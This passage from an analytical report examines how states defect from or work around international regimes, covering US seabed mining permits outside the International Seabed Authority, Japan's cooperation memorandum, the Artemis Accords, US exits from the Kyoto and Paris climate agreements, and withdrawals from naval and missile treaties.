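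On 9 November The Metals Company said it expected NOAA to decide on the combined application by mid-December, according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026). NOAA had not announced a decision by early December.

A November 2026 sale of seabed leases is a separate matter because the Authority has no jurisdiction over seabed that the United States controls as a coastal state. Tomassoni (2026), in *Trump Administration Awards First-Ever Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Leases*, reported that a company bid $6 million for access to 31.5 million acres of American federal waters.

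### Whether a non-party may mine the Area

NOAA holds that the Authority regulates mining by parties to the Convention, while NOAA regulates mining by Americans. NOAA is right about the treaty, so American mining would be unlawful only if the ban on appropriating the Area has also become customary law.

The evidence that the common heritage principle is customary international law is fairly strong. The UN General Assembly declared the Area the common heritage of humankind in 1970 with no votes against, and no state has tried to appropriate any of it in the three decades since the Convention took effect. In the International Seabed Authority's *Consideration of a request for an advisory opinion* (2026), however, the secretary-general acknowledged that no international tribunal has explicitly declared the principle to be custom.

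The United States can also argue that it is exempt, because a state that objects consistently while a customary rule is forming is not bound by it. *Deep Sea Mining and the Logic of Contracting Around the Commons*, a *Just Security* essay, notes that even critics of the Trump administration accept that the United States has questioned the Convention's approach to seabed mining from the start. But the United States voted for the 1970 declaration, so its objections may have come too late if the rule had already formed by then. It also signed the 1994 Agreement, so opponents of the permits can argue that it must not defeat that agreement's purpose.

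Even if the ban on claiming the seabed is customary international law, a rule about the minerals themselves may not be. Fishers can own the fish they catch on the high seas even though no state owns the sea, and the United States argues that the same is true of nodules. No court has decided the question.

### How the members have responded

At the July 2026 meetings the Authority's members unanimously reaffirmed its exclusive right to regulate mining in the Area. None has left the Convention or started licensing mines of its own. This commitment has been easy to keep because no one has begun commercial mining under American law either. It will be harder to keep if American permits lead to production, because companies that still lacked the Authority's permission would then lose the best sites and the early customers to a competitor.

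The Authority cannot discipline the United States, so it turned to the two subsidiaries, which are bound by its contracts. In July 2025 the Council ordered an inquiry into whether contractors were meeting their obligation to act within the Convention's legal framework. The secretary-general wrote to 21 contractors in January 2026. All of them reported no problems, and two also called the inquiry unlawful. In March the Legal and Technical Commission identified NORI and one other contractor for closer attention and gave NORI until 31 May to answer questions.

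NORI asked for the evidence and criteria behind the decision to single it out, and the Commission's chair replied that the Commission was not in session. NORI took the dispute to the Seabed Disputes Chamber, the part of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS) that hears cases about the Area. In its *Application Instituting Proceedings Brought by Nauru Ocean Resources Inc* (2026), the company complained that it had to respond without knowing the case against it. Tonga Offshore Mining brought a parallel case.

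NORI asked the Chamber to halt the inquiry until its final judgment. On 18 July the Chamber unanimously ordered the Authority to follow due process, explain its procedures and questions to NORI, and give the company reasonable time to respond, according to ITLOS's *Seabed Disputes Chamber Delivers Its Order in Case Concerning an Inquiry* (2026). The Chamber also told both sides not to aggravate the dispute. It did not suspend the inquiry and has not ruled on whether NORI broke its contract.

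The Metals Company (2026) welcomed the orders as protecting its subsidiaries' rights, and Greenpeace Canada (2026) described them as a refusal to stop the investigation. Both descriptions are accurate. Hong (2026) concluded in *Before Exploitation Begins* that the orders preserve the Authority's power to supervise contractors but control how it uses that power. In practice, the orders delay the Authority. The Council has given the Commission until the end of the July 2027 session to provide the contractors with the information they requested, and NOAA will probably have ruled on the permit long before then.

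On 20 July 2026, two days before NORI's 15-year contract was due to expire, the Council of the International Seabed Authority (2026) extended it for five years. Greenpeace had urged members to use the decision to respond to unilateral mining, arguing that NORI had gathered data under its contract with the Authority and that the American subsidiary had used them in its applications. Costa Rica and Chile wanted the Council to consider a contractor's good faith in such decisions. France, Germany and several others accepted the extension on condition that it did not limit what the Authority could do after the inquiry.

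The 1994 Agreement left the Council little room to refuse an extension. It entitles a contractor to one if it has made good-faith efforts to carry out its plan but could not prepare to mine because of circumstances beyond its control. The Authority's failure to finish the exploitation regulations is such a circumstance. Refusing while the inquiry was unresolved would also have risked another lawsuit.

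The extension is valuable to The Metals Company even if it mines under an American permit. The contract bars the Authority from awarding the site to anyone else, which keeps out companies from member states while The Metals Company seeks permission elsewhere. Without the contract, it would have had only an American permit, which other states need not respect.

Members disagree about what else to do. By the end of the July session, 46 countries supported a moratorium or precautionary pause on deep-sea mining until scientists understand its effects better. China argued that finishing the regulations was the best answer to unilateral mining. A moratorium would restrain only members, so if American permits went ahead, it would protect less of the seabed and put companies that observed it at a disadvantage. Regulations would give companies a lawful way to mine, but rules rushed to compete with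 NOAA might be weaker than many members want.

The secretary-general proposed asking the Seabed Disputes Chamber for an advisory opinion on three questions: whether the ban on appropriating the Area is customary law, how far members must refuse to recognise claims to the Area, and how far they must refuse to recognise rights in minerals taken outside the Convention's rules. Russia supported the request. China agreed in principle but also wanted to ask what the Authority and individual states may do in response. Britain, Australia and others thought the proposal premature. The Assembly, in which all members sit, postponed the matter to its 2027 session, with Malta collecting drafts in the meantime.

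Some of the hesitation is reasonable, since an opinion that the ban is not customary international law would strengthen the American position. But the delay leaves members uncertain about their obligations if NOAA grants a permit.

### Japan and defection by proxy

*Deep Sea Mining and the Logic of Contracting Around the Commons* argues that a party can gain from defection without defecting itself. Its main example is an agreement Japan signed on 19 March 2026, during a summit between President Trump and Prime Minister Takaichi. In the same week, Japan's delegation in Kingston reaffirmed its commitment to the Authority. Japan has a clear motive, because about 70 per cent of its rare earth imports come from China, which has restricted exports of some of these metals.

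According to the essay, treaties like the Convention hold because states that openly defect face penalties, such as diplomatic isolation and the loss of the treaty's benefits. A party that works with a non-party can obtain minerals and technology while the non-party takes the blame. Since the party has broken no rule, the other parties have no grounds to punish it, and other dissatisfied members can copy the method. The same method could work against a cap on AI training if any capable state stayed outside it.

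Japan would indeed lose a great deal by openly leaving, because a state cannot leave Part XI and keep the rest of the Convention. Japan would give up its vote on the mining rules and the treaty protection for its rights at sea, including those around the remote island of Minamitorishima, where it hopes to mine rare earths.

The next premise, that the United States offers a working alternative to the Authority, is only partly true so far, because NOAA has not issued a permit to The Metals Company. NOAA may license only American citizens and companies, so a Japanese firm would need an American partner or subsidiary. The 1980 Act also covers only nodules, not the mud rich in rare earths that Japan lifted from a depth of 6,000 metres near Minamitorishima in January 2026. Japan needs no American permit there anyway, because the site lies in its own exclusive economic zone. Japan can already pursue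 the minerals it needs most urgently without defecting.

It is also doubtful whether the agreement gives Japan the benefits of defection. The *Memorandum of Cooperation Regarding Deep-Sea Mineral Resource Development*, between Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry and the US Department of Commerce, sets up a working group to share information, exchange technology, consult industry and look for ways to use each other's equipment. It commits neither government to spend money, and either can end it by written notice. It gives Japan no share of any site or minerals. The United States may have gained more, since diplomats saw the memorandum as an extraordinary public show of support for American policy, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Japan, U.S. agree to team up on seabed mining*.

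The remaining premise is that Japan has broken no rule. The Convention contains four duties that bear on this.

| Duty under the Convention | Does the memorandum breach it? | What would raise a serious question |
|---|---|---|
| Article 137(1): do not recognise claims to sovereignty over the Area or appropriation of its resources | No. It recognises no claim to any site. | Accepting that an American permit gives its holder exclusive rights to a site |
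| Article 137(3): do not acquire, or recognise, rights in minerals taken outside Part XI | No. No such minerals have changed hands. | Buying nodules that a company mined under an American permit |
| Article 139: ensure that nationals and companies under the state's control follow Part XI when they work in the Area | No. It authorises no mining. | Allowing a Japanese company to join an American mining venture in the Area |
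| Article 311(6): do not join an agreement that departs from the common heritage principle | Probably not. It creates no legal rights or obligations. | Signing a binding agreement to recognise American permits |

Japan appears not to have breached any of its obligations. The strongest evidence against it is a sentence in the memorandum's preamble that praises the United States for streamlining its regulations and leading the commercial development of seabed minerals. This could be taken as approval of the American licensing system, but approving of a system is different from recognising a particular right under it, and NOAA had not yet granted The Metals Company any right for Japan to recognise.

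But Japan would probably breach the Convention once it started to benefit from American mining. The drafters anticipated this and covered minerals from any source outside Part XI, much as the Non-Proliferation Treaty covers nuclear weapons from any supplier. The essay is therefore right that the memorandum is lawful, since Japan has so far only prepared to benefit, but wrong to suggest that a party could lawfully take most of the benefits of defection. Whether Japan could go further depends on how strictly the Chamber interprets the duty not to recognise rights in minerals taken outside the rules, the subject of one of the three proposed questions. If a smelter in a member state could lawfully buy the nodules, the treaty would leave a real gap for defection by proxy.

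Fishing provides better evidence that the method can work. Regional organisations set catch quotas for their members on the high seas but have no authority over ships flying non-members' flags. The essay describes how a member that finds its quota too small can arrange to move ships to a non-member's register. The extra fish reach the market without the member formally exceeding its quota, and the stock shrinks for everyone. No similar trade in seabed minerals exists yet, and the essay gives no example of another state copying Japan's memorandum.

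### The Artemis Accords

The essay also compares Japan's memorandum to the Artemis Accords, non-binding principles for exploring the Moon and other celestial bodies. The United States introduced the Accords in 2020, and more than 60 states have signed them. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bans states from appropriating celestial bodies but leaves unclear whether anyone may own materials removed from them. A 2015 American law gives American citizens ownership of the resources they extract. The Accords' signatories affirm that extraction is not in itself appropriation. Russia and China had blocked agreement on this interpretation in the UN committee on outer space, so the United States gathered support for it elsewhere.

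In both seabed mining and the Artemis Accords, the United States used non-binding agreements with partners to build support for rules that the multilateral body had not adopted. The cases differ because the United States is a party to the Outer Space Treaty. An Accords signatory that cooperates with it is working with another treaty party on a disputed interpretation, and so is not defecting by proxy.

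The Moon Agreement of 1979 is a closer match. It declares the Moon's resources the common heritage of humankind and has few parties, none of them a leading space power. Australia is a party and has also signed the Artemis Accords with the United States, which is not a party to the Agreement. If Australia took a share of lunar minerals that an American company had extracted, it would be in much the same position as a Japanese buyer of nodules. Saudi Arabia signed the Accords in 2022 and then gave notice that it was leaving the Moon Agreement, which suggests that it did not want to count on reconciling the two.

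The Accords also show that this kind of arrangement, when it succeeds, can split states into competing groups. China and Russia declined to join and set up the International Lunar Research Station, a rival partnership that has attracted other members. The two groups have separate leaders and, so far, no common rules on lunar mining.

### Whether the regime failed or the United States undermined it

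The essay blames the design of the Convention. Companies invest when they can count on keeping the returns, but Part XI makes them share the proceeds with states that bear none of the cost and help write the rules. According to the essay, the interests of some 170 members cannot be reconciled on these terms, which is why no one has mined nodules commercially in the Authority's thirty years. American permits and Japan's memorandum are, on this account, rational responses to a body that cannot do its job.

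There is good evidence that the Authority has been too slow. Nauru and The Metals Company used the treaty's procedure to force a decision, but the Council missed its deadline, and the regulations were still unfinished three years later. The Commission reported in 2026 that many contractors were spending much less on exploration than planned and blamed the missing regulations.

But calling this thirty years of failure is an exaggeration. By the essay's own account, deep-sea mining was not technically or economically viable until recently, so for most of that time there was no industry for exploitation regulations to govern. The Authority did write the exploration rules, and companies and governments signed contracts under them. Some of the recent delay is also deliberate, since dozens of members think mining should not start until scientists know more about the harm it would do.

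The 1994 Agreement is the main difficulty for the essay's explanation. The other states removed the provisions that American critics had called hostile to investment, and the United States still did not join. The essay proposes rebuilding such regimes around secure rights for investors. This might attract companies, but it would not guarantee that the United States would join, judging by what happened in 1994.

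Many of the Authority's members and observers blame the United States instead. They point out that the areas in the American applications overlap with about 80,000 square kilometres that the Authority has reserved for the Enterprise and developing countries. If companies mined these areas under American permits, developing countries would lose sites that the treaty set aside for them. Uncontrolled mining could also lead to overlapping claims and to countries competing to offer the weakest environmental rules. Russia told the Assembly that American actions were weakening the Authority.

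This explanation has a weakness too, because American absence alone did not prevent the regime from functioning. The United States was outside the Convention while the Authority was established, wrote its exploration rules and awarded its contracts, and it made little use of the 1980 Act during those years. It also attends the Authority's meetings as an observer, and in July 2026 it told the Council that it still supported the development of regulations.

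The two explanations are more compatible than either side admits. The Authority's delay gave The Metals Company a reason to look for another route, and American law provided that route. The delay hurt every contractor, but the two that the Commission singled out belong to a company that also had a subsidiary in the United States. Finishing the regulations would remove the excuse that the Authority offers no way to mine, but companies that preferred American terms could still use the 1980 Act. If the United States kept issuing permits after the Council adopted workable rules, the delay could no longer explain its conduct.

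## Withdrawal and return in climate agreements

The United States rejected the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, has left the Paris Agreement of 2015 twice, and has given notice that it will leave the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change of 1992, under which both treaties were made. Parties to the Convention commit to avoiding dangerous warming and meet at a yearly conference, or COP. Kyoto set strict targets for a few dozen countries, while Paris places much lighter obligations on nearly every country. Comparing them helps to show whether strict obligations make an agreement more fragile when the leading power leaves.

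### Kyoto without the United States

Kyoto gave industrialised countries binding emission targets for 2008 to 2012, which would have cut their emissions to roughly 5 per cent below the 1990 level. China, India and other developing countries had no targets. The US Senate had already objected to such an arrangement in 1997, when it unanimously passed the Byrd–Hagel resolution opposing any climate treaty that spared the major emerging economies or hurt the American economy. The Clinton administration signed the protocol in 1998 but never asked the Senate to approve it. In March 2001 the new Bush administration indicated that it considered Kyoto "dead", according to the Congressional Research Service (2001).

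Kyoto's entry-into-force rule made the US withdrawal a serious problem for the other signatories. At least 55 states had to ratify, including industrialised countries responsible for 55 per cent of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions. The United States accounted for 36 per cent, so the protocol could not take effect if countries responsible for more than another nine per cent stayed out. Babiker, Jacoby and colleagues (2002), in *The evolution of a climate regime*, judged that Russia or Japan alone could now block it.

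Both countries used this leverage. Talks in The Hague had collapsed in November 2000, when the European Union refused to let the United States and its allies claim generous credit for carbon absorbed by forests. The EU also wanted a numerical limit on how far countries could buy emission permits abroad instead of cutting emissions at home. In Bonn in July 2001, with the Americans refusing to negotiate, the EU dropped the limit, and Canada, Japan and Russia received forest credits worth 54 million tonnes of carbon. Russia obtained another 15.4 million tonnes in Marrakech that November. Babiker and colleagues observed that the American exit had made the remaining parties more willing to agree, and to accept terms they had opposed when the United States stood to gain most from them. The concessions went to the states whose ratification the parties now needed, not to the United States.

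After Japan ratified in 2002, Kyoto still needed Russia. Russia's emissions had fallen so far with the collapse of the Soviet economy that it could meet its target without effort and have permits left to sell, but it held out for more. The EU had demanded that Russia raise its domestic energy prices to world levels before joining the World Trade Organization. In May 2004 the EU dropped this demand and backed Russia's membership, and Russia pledged to move ahead with Kyoto, as AFP's *EU offers backing for Russian WTO entry, gets Kyoto pledge* (2004) reported. President Putin denied that the two issues were linked, but the Lawrence Journal-World's *EU backs Russia's WTO bid* quoted him as saying that the EU's concession "cannot but affect positively our position" on the protocol. Russia ratified that November, and Kyoto took effect on 16 February 2005, almost four years after the American rejection.

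Australia also stayed out at first. It signed in 1998 but ratified only in December 2007, after a change of government, while the United States was still absent.

### Canada's exit and the second round

Canada ratified Kyoto in 2002 and gave notice of withdrawal in December 2011. Its environment minister, Peter Kent, told parliament that the treaty "will not work" because it did not bind the two largest emitters, the United States and China (IISD, 2011). In the same statement he said that his government had refused to implement Kyoto since taking office in 2006. The American absence gave Canada's government a good argument for leaving, but it had opposed the targets from the start. This fits Aklin and Mildenberger's view that climate policy depends mainly on which domestic side holds power.

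Kent also said that leaving would save Canada $14 billion in penalties, according to Dawn's *Canada withdraws from Kyoto Protocol*. Kyoto had no fines, but a country that missed its target had to make up the shortfall in the next period with 30 per cent added, and it lost the right to use the trading system. Kent's figure was presumably the cost of buying enough permits to comply. The withdrawal took effect on 15 December 2012, according to the United Nations' official notice, *Canada* (2011). That was sixteen days before the end of the five years over which Kyoto measured emissions, so Canada lawfully escaped a target it was about to miss.

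No other country left the Kyoto Protocol, but fewer countries accepted limits for its second round, which ran from 2013 to 2020. Japan, New Zealand and Russia remained parties but took no targets. The countries that did were mainly European, along with Australia. The amendment containing their targets took effect on 31 December 2020, the last day of the round.

### How the Paris Agreement allowed for the Senate

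The Obama administration wanted a climate agreement that would not need the Senate's consent, according to *How US withdrawal might influence cooperation under the Paris climate agreement* (Sælen, Hovi and colleagues, 2020). An American president can accept some international agreements alone, particularly if they add little to commitments that the Senate or Congress has already approved. The negotiators therefore made the procedure binding but let each country set its own target. Every five years each party must submit a climate target, called a nationally determined contribution. It must also report its emissions and undergo a review. Each new target should go further than the last, but no party has a legal duty to achieve its target. In the final hours of the 2015 conference, American delegates insisted on changing "shall" to "should" in a sentence about rich countries' targets.

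President Obama accepted the Paris Agreement in 2016 without a Senate vote, so a later president could reverse the decision just as easily. But a Senate vote might not have prevented withdrawal. The Senate approved the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change in 1992, and President Trump gave notice of withdrawal from that treaty too.

Article 28 of the Paris Agreement lets a party give notice of withdrawal once the agreement has been in force for that party for three years, and the withdrawal takes effect a year later. Unlike the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Paris Agreement does not require a withdrawing party to give reasons.

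| Treaty | American action | Notice or acceptance | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris Agreement | First withdrawal | 4 November 2019 | 4 November 2020 |
| Paris Agreement | Return | 20 January 2021 | 19 February 2021 |
| Paris Agreement | Second withdrawal | 27 January 2025 | 27 January 2026 |
| Framework Convention | Withdrawal | 27 February 2026 | 27 February 2027 |

Trump announced the first withdrawal in June 2017, but Article 28 kept the United States in until the day after the next presidential election. Climate Strategies' *Assessing the US retreat from the Paris Agreement* argued that the delay weakened the signal to other countries, since the exit might never happen. Trump lost the election, and the United States was outside the agreement for only 107 days. The clause gave less protection the second time. Its three-year wait before a country can give notice restarted when the United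 States rejoined in 2021 and ended before Trump returned to office, so he only had to give a year's notice.

The United States was effectively absent for longer than these dates suggest, because Trump stopped carrying out the American emissions target as soon as he announced the first withdrawal. The country legally remained a party for most of his first term.

### Leaving the Convention

On 7 January 2026 Trump signed a memorandum ordering withdrawal from 66 international organisations and treaties, including the Convention and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body, according to WRI's *STATEMENT* (2026). The memorandum had no effect under international law until the United States notified the UN on 27 February. The exit takes effect a year after the notification, under the terms quoted in the United Nations' *United States of America* (2026). In December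 2026 the United States is therefore still a party to the Convention, though it sends no delegation to the conferences. No state has left the Convention before.

Rejoining would be quick under international law. Accession to the Convention takes effect after 90 days, and accession to the Paris Agreement, which is open only to parties to the Convention, takes another 30. A president who took office in January 2029 and applied on the first day could return the United States to both treaties by late May. The process under American law is less certain. Some legal scholars think the Senate's approval in 1992 would still allow a president to rejoin alone, while others think the Senate would have to vote again. No court has decided the question. If a vote were necessary, a minority of senators could keep the United States out of both treaties, as a minority has kept it out of the Law of the Sea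 Convention.

### What the other parties did

In January 2026, more than eight years after Trump first announced a withdrawal, the United States was still the only country to have left the Paris Agreement, according to ESG Today's *U.S. Formally Exits the Paris Agreement (Again)*. Iran, Libya and Yemen are also outside the agreement, but they never joined. In 2017 the political scientist Jessica Green predicted in the Duck of Minerva's *Duck Forum on Paris Withdrawal* that the agreement would not fall apart and that the American exit would unite the other major emitters. She was right about membership, but the other emitters have not been very united.

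Only 13 of 195 parties submitted new climate targets by the deadline of 10 February 2025 (Dunne 2025, *95% of countries miss UN deadline to submit 2035 climate pledges*). This was not obviously a response to Trump, since only five had met the equivalent deadline in 2020, though Australia said it was waiting partly because of uncertainty about the American election. The number of parties with new targets had reached 108 by November 2025, and a draft decision from the 2026 conference put it at 167 (UNFCCC 2026, *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision*).

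The targets themselves are less encouraging. A UN analysis of 154 of them, covering 71 per cent of global emissions, found that they would cut the world's emissions by 6 per cent by 2035, according to Muser Press' *World's climate pledges would cut emissions a tenth of what's needed* (2026). Keeping warming below 2 °C would take a cut of 37 per cent. A year earlier the UN had estimated a 10 per cent cut, but that figure included the American target and guesses for countries that had not yet submitted theirs. Removing the United States therefore explains some of the fall, and replacing guesses with real targets may explain the rest. The five-yearly cycle has not made countries more ambitious either. The IEA's *The new round of NDCs does not imply stronger annual emissions reductions* (2026) found that the new targets would cut emissions no faster each year than the previous ones.

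Climate finance, the money that rich countries give poorer ones to cut emissions and adapt to warming, has suffered more. *Climate-finance pledges fall 70% as countries meet at COP31* (Gabbatiss, 2026) reports that governments have pledged $11.7 billion a year in public money for the next few years, compared with about $40 billion recently. Most earlier pledges expired in 2025, and the United Kingdom is the only major donor to have made a new one. The total will rise if Germany, France and Japan announce theirs, but no one expects a pledge from the United States. Experts interviewed by Gabbatiss blamed the decline on wars, tight budgets and the rise of the far right, so the American exit is at most one cause among several. But it removed one of the five largest donors, and none of the others has filled the gap.

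The United States sent no official delegation to the 2025 conference in Belém, Brazil, or the 2026 one in Antalya, Turkey. Before Belém, China had promised to cut emissions 7 to 10 per cent below their peak by 2035, and the EU had submitted its own target. The parties in Belém could not agree to endorse a plan for moving away from fossil fuels, so they adopted a decision without it. The dispute continued in Antalya, where the EU, the UK and several vulnerable countries rejected the main text because it lacked clear references to curbing fossil fuels, according to Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026). The conference ended without a main text but adopted many smaller decisions.

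Accounts differ on who was to blame for the failure of the COP31 talks. Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, written for an advocacy group that supports developing countries, accuse the EU of threatening to walk out over a plan that more than 100 developing countries did not support. China expressed "deep disappointment" and asked countries to keep their confidence in the process, but it did not break the deadlock. Nuttall (2026), in *War and US absence weigh on failed COP31 climate talks*, reported that several participants missed the American ability, which Europe lacks, to bring along China and Saudi Arabia. A surprise agreement between the United States and China had helped rescue the 2021 conference in Glasgow. But consensus-based talks can fail with the United States present, as they did in The Hague in 2000, and the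 current American government would hardly have argued for moving away from fossil fuels.

### Did weak obligations keep the others in?

The contrast between Kyoto and Paris seems to support this. Canada left Kyoto because of its strict targets, and three more countries declined to renew theirs, whereas no country followed the United States out of Paris. *United States non-cooperation and the Paris agreement* (Urpelainen and Van de Graaf, 2018) argues that governments choose their Paris targets to suit their own domestic politics, so another country's exit does not change whether those targets are worth having. Voters' attitudes also help, since most people in the survey experiments described earlier would not want to follow a defector.

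Membership is a poor measure of a climate agreement's success, because a state gains little by leaving an agreement that lets it choose its own target and miss it without penalty. Governments can weaken their policies and stay. CFi.CN's *美国继续缺席全球气候谈判* (2026), a Chinese version of a newspaper report on Antalya, lists several that have done so. The EU relaxed its plan to phase out petrol cars, New Zealand lowered its methane target, and Canada dropped its consumer carbon charge and a planned cap on oil and gas emissions. Some people interviewed for the report thought the American example had made this easier. Only one member left Kyoto, but most members had no targets to escape.

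Weak obligations also failed to keep the United States in climate agreements. They allowed Obama to join the Paris Agreement, but Trump left it twice and gave notice of withdrawal from the Convention, which sets no emission targets. At most, the evidence shows that undemanding terms give ordinary members little reason to leave. Such terms do not keep a leading power in when its government rejects the agreement's purpose.

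Stricter agreements tend to attract fewer members, but large emission cuts require both strict terms and wide membership. If countries with 90 per cent of the world's emissions each cut theirs by 5 per cent, the total falls by 4.5 per cent. A group with 30 per cent would have to cut by 15 per cent to achieve as much. Each of its members would pay more, because the cheapest cuts come first, and would probably lose more industry to countries outside the group. Some economists and political scientists still favour such "climate clubs", hoping they will grow. Sprinz, Sælen and colleagues (2017), in *The effectiveness of climate clubs under Donald Trump*, found in simulations that clubs did markedly worse without American leadership. If the United States was not leading, it mattered less whether it joined later or resisted.

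### Is repeated exit and return worse than a lasting absence?

A common worry about the Paris Agreement is that the United States does more harm by repeatedly leaving and rejoining than it would by staying out, because other countries cannot rely on its participation or plan for its absence. The most detailed model of the US withdrawal does not test this directly, but it helps show what would have to be true for the worry to be justified.

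Sælen and colleagues simulated 162 countries, with the EU counted as one, that set new targets every five years. In simplified form, the rule for each country is:

pledge = own willingness + r × (others' promises + others' past cuts) ÷ 2

Each country responds to the average cut it sees from the others, giving more weight to larger emitters and less to promises from states that have not yet proved they keep them. The number r, between 0 and 1, measures how strongly it responds. Suppose one state produces a tenth of the emissions counted in that average and cancels a planned cut of 10 percentage points. The average falls by 1 point, and if r is 0.5, the country's own pledge eventually falls by half a point. The other countries then react to one another's lower pledges, so the loss grows.

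The simulations covered about a million combinations of assumptions, divided equally between three cases: the United States never leaves, returns after one presidential term, or returns after two. Very few combinations kept emissions within even a generous budget for 2 °C. If countries never weakened their targets, the share that stayed within it was 0.64 per cent without a withdrawal, 0.33 per cent with a one-term absence and 0.12 per cent with a two-term absence. These are shares of the combinations tested, not probabilities. When r was zero, the withdrawal affected little beyond American emissions. When r was high, from about 2040 the withdrawal reduced other countries' cuts by more than it reduced American cuts. An American exit therefore does the most damage under the conditions in which the Paris Agreement works best.

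Several assumptions are open to dispute. The model excludes negative values of r, which would mean countries do less when others do more, as standard theories of free riding predict. It leaves out cities, American states and companies, many of which kept their own climate commitments. It also assumes the next president restores Obama's level of ambition at once and no further withdrawal follows, which is not what happened after 2021.

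In this model, a longer absence does more harm than a shorter one, so a permanent absence would presumably be worse still. However, the model's assumptions favor a state that returns, because its earlier exit does not count against it. Like every other country, a returning United States starts with no credibility and earns it by making cuts that reviewers confirm. Repeated exits could do more harm than a lasting absence only if the resulting distrust, or the delay while others waited, outweighed the benefit of the cuts the United States made while it was in.

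Kyoto offers some evidence that a clear withdrawal can help the remaining countries agree. Once the United States had left, the others settled in four months a dispute they had failed to resolve for years. At COP31 in Antalya, by contrast, American legislators and governors promised that their country would return to the Paris Agreement "with humility", as Volcovici (2026) reported in *Absent officially, unofficially 'America is all in' at COP31*. Other governments therefore have some reason to wait until 2029 before settling terms that a returning United States might want to change, or funding it might help provide.

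The Kyoto Protocol also fared poorly when the United States stayed out for good. The remaining countries reached agreement quickly by weakening the terms, the United States never took on a target, and the number of countries with targets shrank. No other country has left the Paris Agreement, and members are still submitting new targets, though its looser terms may be the reason. There is no evidence yet that other countries cut emissions less because the United States rejoined and left again than they would have if it had stayed out.

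How a government behaves as a member of an agreement may matter as much as whether it joins or leaves. Some delegates in Antalya were glad that the Trump administration had stayed away, because its representatives had promoted coal at conferences during his first term. Leaving does not always end such obstruction. In 2025 the United States pressed other governments to postpone a vote on shipping emissions. But a state outside the Paris Agreement has no vote on decisions made under it, so it cannot block those that need consensus, as a hostile member can.

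## Withdrawals from arms control treaties

Arms control resembles the rivalry in the worked example more closely than climate policy does, so the other side has a strong reason to match a defection. In most of the cases since 1934, the other side formally matched the defection, often within days or months, but usually took much longer to build the weapons the treaty had banned.

Most of these treaties had only two parties, so either could end the treaty by leaving. The other side could then keep to the limits only voluntarily.

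### Japan and the Washington Naval Treaty

In 1922 the five largest naval powers signed the Washington Naval Treaty, which capped the total tonnage of their battleships and battlecruisers at 525,000 tons each for Britain and the United States, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy. No new ship of these types could exceed 35,000 tons. Any party could end the treaty for all five by giving two years' notice, effective no earlier than the last day of 1936.

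Many Japanese naval officers resented a ratio that held their fleet to 60 per cent of the American one. At talks in London in 1934, Japan asked for a common ceiling for the largest navies. Britain and the United States refused, and on 29 December Japan gave notice that it would withdraw from the Washington Naval Treaty.

In January 1936 Japan walked out of a conference that the treaty required. Britain, France and the United States then signed a weaker treaty, which dropped the caps on total tonnage but still limited the size of ships and guns. Its "escalator" clauses let the parties build larger ones if an outsider did. They raised the limit on guns from 14 to 16 inches in 1937, after Japan refused to accept the lower figure. In 1938 they raised the limit on battleships to 45,000 tons, after Japan refused to disclose what it was building. Japan was building the *Yamato*, a battleship of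 about 64,000 tons.

Britain laid down two battleships on 1 January 1937, the day after the old limits expired. American shipbuilding mattered more over the following decade. Congress had voted in March 1934 to build up to the treaty limits, and it authorised expansions of about 20 per cent in 1938 and 70 per cent in 1940. Between 1941 and 1944 the United States commissioned ten new battleships and Japan two, far below the 60 per cent ratio that Japan had rejected as unfair. The war accounts for much of the American building, but the United States could outbuild Japan because its industry was several times larger, as it already was when Japan gave notice.

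### The end of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty in 1972. It banned nationwide defences against long-range missiles and, after an amendment in 1974, allowed each side 100 interceptors at a single site. If neither side could block a retaliatory strike, neither would gain by striking first or need extra missiles to overwhelm the other's defences.

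On 13 December 2001 President George W. Bush gave the six months' notice that the ABM Treaty required for withdrawal. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Withdrawal From the ABM Treaty* reprints the notice, in which the United States cited states and other groups seeking weapons of mass destruction, and states developing long-range missiles. Bush did not accuse Russia of anything and described relations with it as cooperative.

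Putin (2001), in *Russian President Vladimir Putin's response to the U.S. decision to withdraw*, called the U.S. withdrawal from the ABM Treaty a mistake but said that it did not threaten Russia, which had long been able to penetrate missile defences. He asked for verifiable cuts to between 1,500 and 2,200 warheads on each side. The Christian Science Monitor's *US arms move could spark political fallout for Putin* reported that his chief of the General Staff, however, warned of a new spiral in the arms race. AFP's *Putin Wants To Modify ABM Treaty* (2001) reported Putin as saying that Russia had been ready to accept some changes to the treaty.

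Bush and Putin signed the Moscow Treaty on 24 May 2002, during the notice period for the American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty. It limited each side to 2,200 deployed long-range warheads by the end of 2012, roughly what Bush had already promised to do alone. It had no verification rules of its own, so the two countries relied on inspections under START I, a 1991 treaty that ran until 2009. The Soviet Union had declared that an American exit from the ABM Treaty would be a reason to leave START I, but Russia stayed in.

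Russia responded on 14 June 2002, the day after the American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty took effect, by declaring that START II no longer bound it. START II, signed in 1993, would have cut each side to 3,500 deployed long-range warheads and banned land-based missiles that carry several warheads. Boese (2002), in *Russia Declares Itself No Longer Bound by START II*, called the step more symbolic than substantive because START II had never taken effect. Russia had ratified it in 2000 on condition that the United States approve several agreements, including one clarifying the ABM Treaty, and the United States never did.

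### Did the exit cause an arms race?

Defenders of the US withdrawal from the ABM Treaty point out that Russia stayed calm, kept its other treaties and negotiated new cuts, and that the two countries signed a stricter treaty, New START, in 2010.

Critics of the American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty point to the new weapons that Putin unveiled on 1 March 2018. According to the Arms Control Association's *New Russian Weapons Raise Arms Race Fears*, they included a heavy missile with multiple warheads (Sarmat), a hypersonic glide vehicle (Avangard), a missile launched from aircraft (Kinzhal), a nuclear-powered cruise missile, and an undersea drone that could cross an ocean. Putin said that Russia had been working on advanced weapons ever since the United States left the treaty, and he complained of American missile defences in Romania and Poland and on 35 warships.

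Russia's calm response when the United States announced its withdrawal from the ABM Treaty in 2001 is weak evidence that the withdrawal did no harm. Russia was poor, it already had thousands of warheads, and a new missile can take more than ten years to develop. Defenders of the withdrawal are right that little harm was visible in the first decade, but if it did start a competition, most of the evidence would have appeared only later.

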